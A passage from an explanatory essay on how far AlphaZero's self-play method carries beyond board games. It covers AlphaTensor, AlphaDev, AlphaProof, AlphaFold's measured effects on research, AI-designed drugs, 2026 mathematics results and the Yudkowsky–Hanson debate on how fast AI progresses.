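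AlphaTensor also showed some transfer, which AlphaZero never did. Fawzi and colleagues trained one network on all matrix sizes up to five and found that training on some sizes improved its results on others. These problems are closely related, so this is much less than transfer from chess to Go would have been.

Other researchers soon broke some of AlphaTensor's records. Within days, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer reduced the number of multiplications for 5×5 matrices modulo 2 from 96 to 95. In May 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a method for 4×4 matrices that takes 48 multiplications and works with complex numbers, including real numbers. Like AlphaZero, AlphaEvolve relies on an exact score, but it replaces AlphaZero's learning method with language models trained on human text and code. These models write and revise computer programs, which automatic tests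 then score.

### Sorting short lists

AlphaDev, described by Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, searched for faster versions of the short routines that put a few numbers in order. Programs that sort long lists call these routines repeatedly.

In AlphaDev's game, each move adds one assembly instruction, a basic command for the processor, to a program. The computer then runs the unfinished program on test lists. For programs that sort three numbers, the tests cover every possible order. The reward depends on how many results are correct and on either the program's length or its measured running time. Instead of playing against an opponent, AlphaDev can earn partial credit before the program fully works.

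AlphaDev kept AlphaZero's search and its method of training. The researchers added one network that reads the program written so far and another that tracks the contents of the processor's memory. They also gave it separate value estimates for correctness and speed, and excluded illegal or redundant instructions. It started without any example programs and needed at most two days of training. When it aimed for the shortest program, it needed these numbers of instructions:

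| Routine | Human benchmark | AlphaDev |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 3 numbers | 18 | 17 |
| Exactly 4 numbers | 28 | 28 |
| Exactly 5 numbers | 46 | 42 |
| Up to 3 numbers | 33 | 21 |
| Up to 4 numbers | 66 | 37 |
| Up to 5 numbers | 115 | 63 |

One of its discoveries removes an instruction from the standard program for sorting three numbers. At one point, that program finds the smallest of A, B and C. An earlier step has already ensured that B is no larger than C, so comparing A with B is enough.

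The maintainers of a widely used C++ library accepted AlphaDev's routines for sorting three, four and five numbers, the first change to that part of the library in over a decade. The new code was up to 70 per cent faster on lists of five, but only about 1.7 per cent faster on lists of more than 250,000. *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks* (2025) reports that AlphaDev's routines for six to eight numbers consistently improved merge sort, a common way to sort long lists. Most of the variable-length routines made no significant difference.

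Mankowitz and colleagues also tested whether the task required reinforcement learning by comparing AlphaDev with a random search method that had at least as much computing power and time. Starting from scratch, random search did worse, although it tried up to 31 trillion programs and AlphaDev tried at most 12 million. When it started from a good human-written program, it matched AlphaDev on the three simpler, fixed-length routines with less computation, but AlphaDev still found faster programs for lists of varying length.

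*Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) presented a simple handwritten routine for sorting three numbers that seemed to be faster than AlphaDev's, which took about 6 per cent longer by Neri's timings. Neri's routine has 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's. AlphaDev had minimised length as a stand-in for speed, because short programs of this kind are usually fast, so the researchers did not get the objective function exactly right even for a problem this well defined.

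### Compressing video

MuZero's main practical use has been in video compression. In 2022 DeepMind applied it to VP9, a format that YouTube uses. The encoder has to decide how much detail to keep in each frame. Using more data for one frame leaves less for the others, so the encoder has to plan these choices across the whole video, much like moves in a game.

The objective was more complicated than winning at chess, because the program had to make the picture as good as possible without exceeding a target size. The researchers therefore had MuZero compete with itself. It won if it did better than its recent attempts at the same video, and otherwise it lost. The rest of the method changed little. Because MuZero used a learned model, the search did not have to run the real encoder for every option.

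In DeepMind's tests, MuZero produced files about 6 per cent smaller than VP9's standard method did at the same quality. On part of YouTube's live traffic, they were about 4 per cent smaller. That is valuable for a company with so much video, but newer formats such as AV1, which engineers designed by hand, save considerably more.

### Proving theorems

AlphaProof, DeepMind's program for mathematics, is the most important of these cases because it combines AlphaZero's method with a language model. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

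Suppose the goal is to prove that the sum of two even numbers, 2m and 2n, is even. The first move might propose m + n as half of the sum. Lean then replaces the goal with a simpler one, that 2m + 2n equals 2(m + n). The next move applies ordinary algebra, which leaves nothing to prove and wins the game. Wrong steps cannot win because Lean rejects them.

Lean therefore meets all three of the 2018 conditions. The program has complete information about what it must prove, the proof either passes or fails, and Lean is the simulator. AlphaProof searches for proofs as AlphaZero searches for moves, and its network learns from the proofs the search finds.

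But unlike AlphaZero's, this network could not start from random values. Two players who choose random moves in Go still produce a winner, so AlphaZero had results to learn from in its first games. Random steps almost never produce a proof. If a proof takes ten steps, and only one in a thousand possible steps is right each time, a program that picks steps at random will succeed on average once in 10<sup>30</sup> attempts. MuZero scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge for the same reason.

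DeepMind therefore began with a language model that had learned from human text and code which proof steps are plausible. According to *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), AlphaProof first learned from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by working with Lean. Another language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into tens of millions of formal ones. These varied in difficulty, so AlphaProof usually had some that it could only just solve.

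At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Their combined score was 28 out of 42, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. For the hard problems, AlphaProof generated variations of the problem and trained on them until it found a proof. *Nature* published the full method in November 2025.

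By then, other systems had done better. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a score of 35 points, enough for gold, with language models that worked in ordinary language and within the time limit. AI systems have since solved open research problems in mathematics.

The four applications compare as follows:

| Program | What decides success | Substitute for an opponent | Human solutions in training |
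|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor | Exact arithmetic and the number of moves | Puzzles made backwards and equivalent forms | None |
| AlphaDev | Tests on a processor, with length or running time | Partial credit | None |
| MuZero for VP9 | Picture quality and file size | Its own earlier attempts | None |
| AlphaProof | Lean's proof checker | Problems of varying difficulty | Formal proofs, text and code |

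These cases show that AlphaZero's method works beyond board games. They also support the critics' account of when it works, since in every case a computer could score an attempt reliably and with little computation. None required the program to deal with hidden information or act in a physical environment.

### Language models as the other route to generality

The main evidence against learning from a blank slate comes from large language models. Developers first train these models to predict the next word, or part of a word, in an enormous amount of human text. A single model can then write poetry, solve physics problems and summarise legal documents. The broadest AI systems of 2026, including GPT-6 and Gemini 4, were first trained this way.

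According to McDowell, Hassabis told his Stanford audience that the only scientific surprise of the past 15 years had been how well these models worked for language. He had not expected a system to learn language from the internet without acting in the real world or a simulated one. He suggested that people who rate a model's answers pass on some of their own experience of the world. If so, the models get that experience second-hand, whereas DeepMind's game-playing systems learned by acting for themselves.

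After training language models on text, developers improve them with reinforcement learning. At first they rewarded answers that people preferred, and later they also rewarded correct solutions to problems that a computer can check. According to The Decoder, the models that "reason" before answering grew out of reinforcement learning, the technology behind AlphaGo.

The Chinese company DeepSeek showed in January 2025 how much the second stage can add. To make R1-Zero, it took a model that had learned from text and rewarded it for correct answers, mainly in mathematics and programming, without first showing it examples of human reasoning. The model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. In a passage that Silver and Sutton quote, DeepSeek's researchers wrote, "we simply provide it with the right incentives".

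The field seems to have bypassed AlphaZero. Language models got their breadth from human text, which AlphaZero's developers had tried to do without. Most of them also learn without its tree search. DeepSeek's researchers tried a search inspired by AlphaZero but could not make it work at scale, partly because a text can continue in far more ways than a chess game and partly because it was hard to train a model to estimate value well.

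The alternative view is that the second stage returns to AlphaZero's approach. A reasoning model generates its own attempts, learns from the results and can find solutions that nobody showed it, much as AlphaZero found new openings. On this view, DeepMind understood how a system could surpass its teachers but wrongly thought the system could do without them.

The evidence fits the second view better if AlphaZero's approach means learning from one's own results, and the first view better if it means starting without human examples. Reinforcement learning is also much older than AlphaZero, so AlphaZero deserves only part of the credit for its return. The original AlphaGo is a closer precedent than AlphaZero because it imitated human games before it improved through self-play. DeepMind dropped the human games because Go did not need them, but developers had to bring human examples back for problems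 where random attempts never succeed.

### The era of experience

David Silver, AlphaZero's lead developer, and Richard Sutton accept part of the criticism. They write that agents like AlphaZero "did not leap the gap" from simulations, where the reward is precise, to open-ended real-world problems. They also say that human data gave language models a generality that the game-playing agents lacked.

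But Silver and Sutton think agents lost the ability to discover knowledge for themselves. They argue that useful human data is running out and that imitation cannot produce discoveries people have not made. They imagine that a system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might explain a physical event by spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago might explain it by Newton's mechanics. People had to make predictions and test them against the world to get beyond each way of thinking.

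They propose agents that differ from the language models of the time in four ways. The agents would learn continuously over months or years instead of starting afresh with each conversation. They would act on the world through computers, sensors and laboratory equipment. Their rewards would come from measured results, not a person's opinion of a plan, and they would find their own ways of reasoning instead of copying human ones.

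The proposal addresses two of the objections from 2018. To deal with unclear objectives, it would have a neural network choose a reward that suits the user's aim. If someone wanted to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and step count, then adjust the mixture if the user was dissatisfied. The agent would still pursue a measured result, but people could correct a bad choice of measure. Silver and Sutton admit that this does not guarantee the agent will do what people want, and Tay showed how quickly a system can go wrong when its measure is poor.

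The agent would replace the simulator with a learned model of the world and plan with it, as MuZero does. Bengio's objection applies here, because errors in such a model matter more when reality is complicated. Real-world results also arrive slowly, and Silver and Sutton themselves note that drug trials "cannot be completed overnight". They see some benefit in the delay, since it may slow down an AI system that is improving itself.

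Silver and Sutton's strongest examples, AlphaProof and DeepSeek's model, come from mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Both systems also started with human data. They are good evidence that experience can take a system beyond imitation, but not that it can replace human data altogether or that the method will work where results are slow and ambiguous. Silver and Sutton's essay allows for some human data, since a small amount may make a large amount of independent learning possible.

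### Ineffable Intelligence

Fortune (2026) reported that Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to start Ineffable Intelligence in London. The company has the stricter aim of building a "superlearner" that acquires knowledge and skills without relying on human data, according to Tech.eu's *Ineffable Intelligence launches with record-breaking $1.1B Seed round* (2026). In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by the investment firm Sequoia, Huang and Lin wrote that the superlearner would learn everything from its own experience, from basic motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs, with "no pre-training".

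Investors put $1.1 billion into Ineffable Intelligence in April 2026, Europe's largest first funding round, at a valuation of $5.1 billion. In June the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). By September the company, then ten months old and without a product, had hired six people with the title of cofounder, four of them from Google DeepMind (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*).

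Constantin summarises Silver as arguing that language models cannot reach superintelligence because they only recombine what people have written. This argument is convincing for models that only imitate, but less so for the language models of 2026, which also learn from the results of their own attempts. Silver's alternative is to have agents learn by acting in simulated worlds. The plan still depends on a good simulator, and the company will have to show that what its agents learn there carries over to reality.

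Ineffable Intelligence could provide the best test yet of learning without human data. If an agent trained this way became competent at a wide range of unfamiliar tasks, it would be much stronger evidence for AlphaZero's approach than any of the programs described here. So far the company has only funding and a team. Three of the new cofounders worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which needed human games to get started.

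## Results in science and medicine as evidence for the second step

AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, solved a major scientific problem while the first step of the founders' plan was still incomplete. It is not AGI or an application of AlphaZero's method, and it learned from structures that biologists had worked out by experiment over about 50 years. In 2026, general-purpose models from other laboratories began to settle famous open problems in mathematics. Both are evidence that AI can advance science, but a shortage of good ideas or predictions is not always what holds a field back.

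### The protein problem

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. The biochemist Christian Anfinsen argued that each sequence of amino acids adopts a specific shape, which raised the question of whether anyone could predict the shape from the sequence alone.

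An average protein could take about 10<sup>300</sup> shapes, by Hassabis's estimate (Hassabis and Manyika), so trying every one is hopeless. Mohnen and Gans (2026) add in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* that even when researchers had a set of candidate shapes, no scoring rule could reliably pick the correct one from the many that were nearly as plausible.

Biologists therefore relied on experiments, which can take months or years and often cost $100,000 or more per protein. By the time DeepMind took up the problem, they had placed about 150,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive.

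Since 1994, researchers have measured progress in predicting protein structures through a competition called CASP. One of its scores, GDT_TS, is the average percentage of amino acids that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their true positions. A score above 90 is close to experimental quality. According to Google DeepMind's review *AlphaFold two years on* (2024), predictions rarely reached that level until 2020, when AlphaFold 2 did so for most of the competition's proteins.

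DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 in July 2021, along with hundreds of thousands of predicted protein structures. By 2022 a free database held over 200 million. Determining that many by experiment would cost $20 trillion at $100,000 each. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

### How AlphaFold differs from AlphaZero

In McDowell's transcript of the Stanford conversation, Hassabis calls protein folding closely analogous to Go. He says that in both, a learned model narrows an enormous search, and that for a protein the objective is to minimise its free energy.

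AlphaFold 2 resembles AlphaZero more in general strategy than in how the program works. Unlike AlphaZero, it has no tree search. Its network converts a protein's sequence, together with related sequences from other organisms, directly into a structure. It learned mainly by matching structures that experimenters had already found, whereas AlphaZero learned without human-gathered answers.

AlphaFold did produce some of its own training data. Mohnen and Gans note that it also learned from its confident predictions for proteins whose structures nobody had solved. This is a little like self-play, but the rules determined who had won each of AlphaZero's games. AlphaFold had no such check on its predictions, and it had to train on experimental structures before its predictions were worth learning from.

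At Stanford, Hassabis called AlphaFold "a specialized hybrid system" and said he would have preferred to develop AGI slowly in a shared research facility like CERN, the European physics laboratory. AGI might then have arrived ten years later, but researchers could have split off specialised systems along the way to work on diseases. So he does not think the first step must be finished before the second can begin.

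### What AlphaFold changed in research

A correct prediction is useful to science only if researchers do something with it. Economists and policy researchers have measured what they did in several ways. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, analysed 5 million publications, patents, clinical articles and protein structures. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, followed research on about 547,000 proteins from 2017 to 2024. Mohnen and Gans studied laboratory work on about 530,000. Their main results answer different questions:

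| Study | Comparison | Result after AlphaFold |
|---|---|---|
| Ampudia Vicente and Richardson | Researchers who built on AlphaFold and other structural biologists | 45–49% higher rate of submitting experimental structures |
| Hill and Stein | Proteins without and with an experimental structure before AlphaFold | 16–25% relative rise in basic research on those without |
| Mohnen and Gans | Proteins that AlphaFold predicts well and badly | 41% relative rise in experimental structures for those it predicts well |

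The first result is the weakest evidence of cause and effect. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on their earlier records but could not rule out that well-funded or ambitious ones were more likely to adopt AlphaFold. They also counted anyone who cited AlphaFold as a user, which probably overstates the number of users. Adopters' output of papers rose by only 2.5 per cent. Google DeepMind supported the study, but the Innovation Growth Lab carried it out and kept full control of the methods and the report.

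In its summary of the study, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that research linked to AlphaFold was twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles. It left out the finding that the researchers and laboratories behind the work saw no significant increase in clinical citations.

Hill and Stein made a better comparison, between proteins that already had an experimental structure when AlphaFold's predictions came out and proteins that did not. Only about 8 per cent of the proteins in their source database had one. The predictions added little for those proteins but were new information for the rest. If AlphaFold affects research, the number of papers about proteins without an experimental structure should have grown faster afterwards than the number about proteins with one.

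The study compared growth rates because the solved proteins started with at least nine times as many papers each. If papers about solved proteins rose from 1,000 to 1,100 and papers about unsolved ones from 100 to 134, the relative increase would be 1.34 / 1.10 − 1, or about 22 per cent, which matches one of the study's main estimates. By 2024 the estimates had reached 35 to 40 per cent. AlphaFold probably caused much of the change, because the two groups had followed similar trends before it, and papers about unsolved proteins cited it about 50 per cent more often than the others did. But the measure is relative, so it would also rise if researchers switched from solved to unsolved proteins without adding to the total amount of research.

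AlphaFold has not replaced laboratory work. Hill and Stein found that biologists kept depositing experimental structures at almost the same rate. One reason is that the predictions are imperfect. Hill and Stein cite a comparison by Terwilliger and colleagues in which about 10 per cent of the amino acids that AlphaFold had placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of position. Another reason is that AlphaFold 2 usually predicts a protein's default shape, while a biologist may need to know its shape when a drug or another protein is attached.

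Biologists also use the predictions to make experiments easier. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, they often interpret their measurements by starting from a similar structure that is already solved. Proteins without a solved relative used to be much harder to study this way, but now a prediction can serve as the starting point. Among structures of such proteins for which researchers reported a starting model, more than half had used one from AlphaFold by the end of the period.

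Mohnen and Gans give a less encouraging account of where experimental effort went. Among proteins that AlphaFold predicts well, the number of additional structures for proteins biologists had already solved rose by 64 per cent. The number of first structures for unsolved proteins did not rise, and the proteins that were newly solved tended to be close relatives of solved ones. Experimenters produced more structures of proteins in new shapes or bound to other molecules, and fewer of proteins from new families or with new kinds of fold.

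This seems to contradict Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, who found that AlphaFold's adopters worked on more unusual structures. Both results could be right, because theirs covers only adopters, while the other covers proteins across the whole field. Hill and Stein's finding that research on unsolved proteins rose is compatible with both, since they excluded papers about structures and counted work on topics such as function and disease. Deposits can also rise for well-predicted proteins relative to others while the overall rate stays about the same.

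The shift that Mohnen and Gans found matters for later AI systems because they will learn from today's experiments. Each laboratory chooses the work most useful to it and has little reason to solve a remote protein just to provide training data for a future program.

### Isomorphic Labs and the first drugs

Hassabis has pursued medicine more directly than any other part of "everything else". In 2021 he founded Isomorphic Labs, an Alphabet company that designs drugs with AI. He told Fortune (*How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma*, 2026) that knowing a protein's structure is "only one small part" of drug discovery. Chemists also need to know where a compound will attach to the protein and what it will do there, so Isomorphic has built further models to predict this.

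These models have improved. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) describes a technical report that Isomorphic published in February. On structures least like those in its training data, Isomorphic's system predicted a small molecule's position correctly about half the time, compared with about a quarter for AlphaFold 3, AlphaFold 2's successor. The difference was smaller for structures more like the training data.

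Progress towards patients has been slower than Hassabis expected. In January 2025 he said he hoped to have "AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of the year", according to Gulf News' *DeepMind expects clinical trials for AI-designed drugs this year* (2025). A year later he changed the date to the end of 2026, which Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026) described as a delay. Quartz (2026) reported in May that Hassabis said he "misspoke" and had meant pre-clinical trials, which come before tests on people. Most listeners would have understood his original statement to mean human trials.

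On 17 November 2026 Isomorphic Labs announced $5 billion of new investment, bringing the total from its three announced rounds to $7.7 billion. It reported positive preclinical results in cancer and immunology but was still preparing its first programmes for clinical trials (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). It published no data with the announcement and did not name its first candidate or give a date for the first human dose, so there is no evidence yet from patients that its drugs work. The investment shows that its backers expect them to, and large drug companies including Eli Lilly, Novartis and Johnson & Johnson have signed research agreements with it.

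Even good candidates would probably fail more often than not. According to an OpenAI document on drug development, 7.9 per cent of drugs that enter the first phase of human trials are eventually approved. Isomorphic had about 17 drug programmes in early 2026. If all of them reached human trials and did no better than average, one or two would be approved. AI could improve those odds, but only trials can show whether it has.

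### The 2026 results in mathematics

The strongest evidence for the second step now comes from general-purpose models applied to mathematics. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, posted a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem.

The problem concerns linear operators, which are rules for transforming a space, such as rotations and stretches. An invariant subspace is a part of the space that the operator maps into itself. For example, a rotation about a vertical axis keeps points in the horizontal plane through the origin within that plane, so the plane is an invariant subspace. In a complex space with a finite number of dimensions greater than one, every linear operator has an invariant subspace other than the whole space and the zero point. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether the same is true in a separable, infinite-dimensional Hilbert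 space, a standard setting for quantum mechanics. In this version of the problem, the operator can stretch vectors only by a limited factor, and the subspace must include its own limit points.

Claude solved the invariant subspace problem in the negative by constructing an operator with no nontrivial invariant subspace, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), an article on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras. An internal Anthropic model found the argument, the company's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

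This was one of many such results. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, more than from 1992 to 2025. Counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300, slightly less than their share of human results, so the models were doing more than finding counterexamples.

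Some of the new mathematics concerns practical methods. In November, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, the problem of finding the best plan under a set of linear constraints, such as limits on materials and labour. "Strongly polynomial" means that the number of arithmetic steps grows moderately with the number of variables and constraints and does not depend on how many digits the data have. Sophie Huiberts (2026), an optimisation researcher, described it in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* as an answer to one of the field's two big open problems, and OpenAI's models also answered the other.

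These results support the founders' belief that a general system could be applied to many problems. AlphaFold could not support that belief because it handles only one kind of problem. However, the results came from Anthropic and OpenAI models that started with human text, so they are much weaker evidence for DeepMind's original approach of starting with games than for the idea behind its plan.

Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check a formal proof, as it did with AlphaProof's, and a correct proof needs no experiment. Hassabis has argued that solving a stated problem is not the hardest part of science. Early in 2026 he told Manyika that AI systems lacked the creativity to come up with a conjecture as meaningful as the Riemann hypothesis, a famous claim about the distribution of prime numbers. AI helped to prove that hypothesis in November, but a person had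 posed it in 1859. The new results show that AI can be very good at answering questions mathematicians already considered important, but they provide less evidence about whether a model can decide which new questions are worth asking.

### Experiments, trials and institutions as bottlenecks

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that more capable AI will speed up science as much as its developers expect. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that inventing a method, building useful products with it and getting people to adopt them are separate processes, and that the later ones are often limited by how fast people and institutions change. In *Could AI slow science?* (2025) they point out that the number of scientific papers has grown enormously but progress has not kept pace. If something other than producing papers is holding science back, they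 argue, using AI to produce more is like widening a road when the delay is at a tollbooth.

Derek Lowe, a chemist who has spent his career in drug research, argued in *Why AlphaFold won't revolutionise drug discovery* (2022) that finding a protein's structure is rarely the slowest part of developing a drug. Most candidates that reach human trials fail, often because the company chose the wrong biological target or the drug has unforeseen harmful effects. A more accurate structure does not solve either problem.

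Hill and Stein's data fit Lowe's argument so far. They counted published tests of whether possible drug molecules act on particular proteins, an early stage of drug discovery. Unlike basic research, these tests showed no significant shift towards the proteins whose structures AlphaFold had revealed. Hill and Stein suggest that biologists must first find out what these proteins do and how they contribute to disease. A shortage of promising proteins probably isn't what explains the lack of a shift, because up to 4,500 may be suitable targets and approved drugs act on only about 15 per cent of them.

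The result is not conclusive because the estimates are imprecise, the data end in 2024, and drug companies often keep such tests private. The rise in basic research may also lead to more drug research later.

By OpenAI's figures, the full path from research to an approved drug takes 12 to 15 years, including a median of 8.3 years for clinical development. If AI eliminated all the time before trials and left the trials unchanged, development would still take at least 8.3 years, making it about 1.4 to 1.8 times as fast. That would be valuable, but it is a much smaller speedup than Hassabis hopes for in drug discovery, which he said at Stanford he wants to reduce from years to months or even weeks. Because his hope concerns only discovery, patients would still wait most of a decade for a new drug even if he achieved it.

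Larger gains would have to come from shorter trials or fewer failures. The average trial length rose from 83.1 months in 2008–2013 to 89.8 in 2014–2018. Institutions can speed up, though, and the US drug regulator has cut its review time from 26.6 months to 9.9. AI might reduce failures by predicting which targets matter and which compounds are toxic. Hassabis hopes eventually to simulate a whole cell, so that researchers could explore ideas on a computer and use the laboratory only to confirm them. He told Manyika that this would require modelling chains of interactions among many molecules, whereas AlphaFold 3 models interactions between pairs.

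AlphaFold is a partial answer to Narayanan and Kapoor. Protein structure was a real bottleneck for some research, and removing it changed the direction of that research without greatly increasing the number of papers. The Innovation Growth Lab, commenting on Ampudia Vicente and Richardson's study, concluded that AI's main bottleneck is now how well it fits into existing scientific work. It thought AlphaFold had done comparatively well because it is free, accessible and accurate.

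### Problems that are conflicts of interest or value

A different objection is that some problems have no solution for an intelligent system to find. In *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013), the writer Evgeny Morozov criticised what he called solutionism, the habit of treating complicated social situations as well-defined problems with computable answers. People may disagree about whether something is a problem, or about who should bear the burden of changing it.

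Climate change is both a technical and a political problem. AI might help to design a better battery or fusion reactor, but it cannot calculate how much today's taxpayers owe to future generations, or whether a poor country should give up cheap coal. An AI system could describe the consequences of each choice and perhaps suggest a compromise, but the parties would still have to accept it. This objection would apply even to a perfect AGI, while the objection that slow experiments and trials limit progress weakens as they become faster.

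Hassabis replies that by "everything else" he mainly meant science and medicine. He also told the Stanford audience that even if the technology were built safely, economic questions about who benefits and philosophical questions about purpose and meaning would remain, and he called on economists and philosophers to work on them.

The reply answers much of Morozov's objection, but Hassabis has not always limited the aim so narrowly. His 2016 examples included macroeconomics and financial systems, where a policy that helps one group often harms another. Medicine involves conflicting interests too. At Stanford, he noted that drug companies neglect some diseases of poor countries because treating them is unprofitable. DeepMind has worked with the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative, whose researchers can use AlphaFold's protein structures instead of having to determine the structures themselves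 first. If drug design became cheap enough, he said, Isomorphic could develop such treatments without needing a financial return. Lower costs would make the conflict easier to resolve, but somebody would still have to choose to pay for the trials and distribute the medicine.

### Hassabis's worry about a race

Hassabis also worries that competition between laboratories will make the first step dangerous. The success of chatbots turned AI into a commercial product, and he described the resulting competition as perhaps the most ferocious ever, along with rivalry between the United States and China. He said the leaders of the main laboratories all want to avoid a catastrophe. But a company that takes longer to make a system safe may fall behind one that releases sooner. He called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and all end up worse off.

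Hassabis thinks governments will have to be involved, with rules that can change quickly as the risks become clearer, because a law written for the systems of two years ago would already be out of date. He also admitted that leading scientists would not agree on a short list of the necessary checks. DeepMind is one of the competitors, so he has an interest in how such rules turn out, but his account of the race still illustrates the kind of problem Morozov described. A better algorithm could help test whether a system is safe, but it would not by itself give any company a reason to wait for the others.

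## What experts concluded and forecast

The urgency of any such race depends on how soon AGI could arrive. Experts have been arguing since 2017 about what DeepMind's game-playing programs imply about this, and several of their forecasts can now be compared with what happened.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had been debating the speed of AI progress since 2008. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI system might improve so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". Hanson expected slower progress from many firms, each contributing specialised parts and knowledge.

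In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. The program discarded all the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries and played better. As Yudkowsky understood him, Hanson had argued that such accumulated knowledge would prevent AI from advancing rapidly in many fields at once. The program was also simple enough for one laboratory to build without buying components from a wider industry. Computer Go had gone from never threatening a professional to far above human level in about two years, without any program redesigning itself.

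Yudkowsky accepted that AlphaGo was clearly not a general AI and that Go is a closed system suited to self-play. But he argued that if progress had to be slow and piecemeal even for systems as general as people, much narrower systems should not already be making jumps like AlphaGo's.

Hanson replied that the debate was about abilities as broad as the world economy. Computer science already had many simple, general tools that outperform people at particular tasks, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data. He considered AlphaGo Zero a welcome addition, but thought finding one more tool was little evidence of how many AGI would need. Programmers solve most real problems with complicated combinations of simple tools, and Hanson expected AGI to require them too. He thought progress averaged over all fields had been so slow that AGI might take centuries.

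He had made a related argument in an earlier post about Go on his blog, Overcoming Bias. A single innovation sometimes makes a big difference to a product, but most of the value comes from many small improvements. The advance in Go could therefore be one of the rare big jumps and still be a poor guide to progress elsewhere.

Hanson had the better argument about generality, since success in one unusually convenient field cannot show how well a method would work in others. Yudkowsky's evidence about speed was stronger, because AlphaGo Zero showed that a program that can practise freely need not stop improving when it reaches human skill.

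People differed on how surprising that speed was. Yudkowsky wrote that he would have lost money betting against it. But shortly before the match with Lee Sedol in March 2016, forecasters on two public prediction sites, Good Judgment Open and Metaculus, gave AlphaGo about a 65 per cent chance of winning, though they already knew that it had beaten Fan Hui.

### How the two arguments fared

Yudkowsky suggested that other developers could not simply build their own AlphaGo Zero because they lacked Google's chips, DeepMind's expertise or both. But about two years later, Facebook and David Wu had each built strong Go programs. In 2026, leading general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reached nearly perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 within ten weeks of one another. So far, these results fit Hanson's expectation that no laboratory would get far ahead of all the others.

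Yudkowsky did better on accumulated knowledge. He anticipated the reply that the real world, unlike Go, contains many facts that took people centuries to discover, and that an AI could not absorb them quickly. He proposed writing this assumption down and watching for evidence against it. Large language models have since provided that evidence, although they absorbed the knowledge from human text, a kind of help AlphaGo Zero did not have.

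Hanson's view that AGI would need a complicated combination of tools now looks much weaker, and so does his estimate that it would take centuries. A single trained model can write software, prove theorems and learn unfamiliar games. Yudkowsky later wrote that he had been unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity such systems needed and how quickly they improved with more computing power. If computing power alone could take a system beyond human ability, he now thought it more plausible that AI might stay well short of superintelligence for a while.

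Neither man could have established any of this from AlphaGo Zero. The decisive evidence came from later systems trained differently.

### What AI researchers expected

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions were the same as in surveys from 2016 and 2022, so changes in opinion can be tracked.

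One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which the survey defined as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. The combined forecasts gave these dates for a 50 per cent chance:

| Survey | Date |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2047 |

The forecast date for human-level AI changed little between 2016 and 2022, although DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero, MuZero and AlphaFold 2 in those years. As a group, AI researchers apparently did not think these programs had brought human-level AI much closer than they already expected. The 2016 forecasts may have allowed for AlphaGo's success, and the respondents were not all the same people. But the forecast date moved 13 years earlier in the year after the 2022 survey, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared.

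A combined forecast can hide large disagreements. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each respondent's three pairs of dates and probabilities, then averaged the curves. If half the respondents thought an event had a 90 per cent chance of happening by 2047 and the other half thought it had a 10 per cent chance, the average would be 50 per cent, even though no respondent gave that figure.

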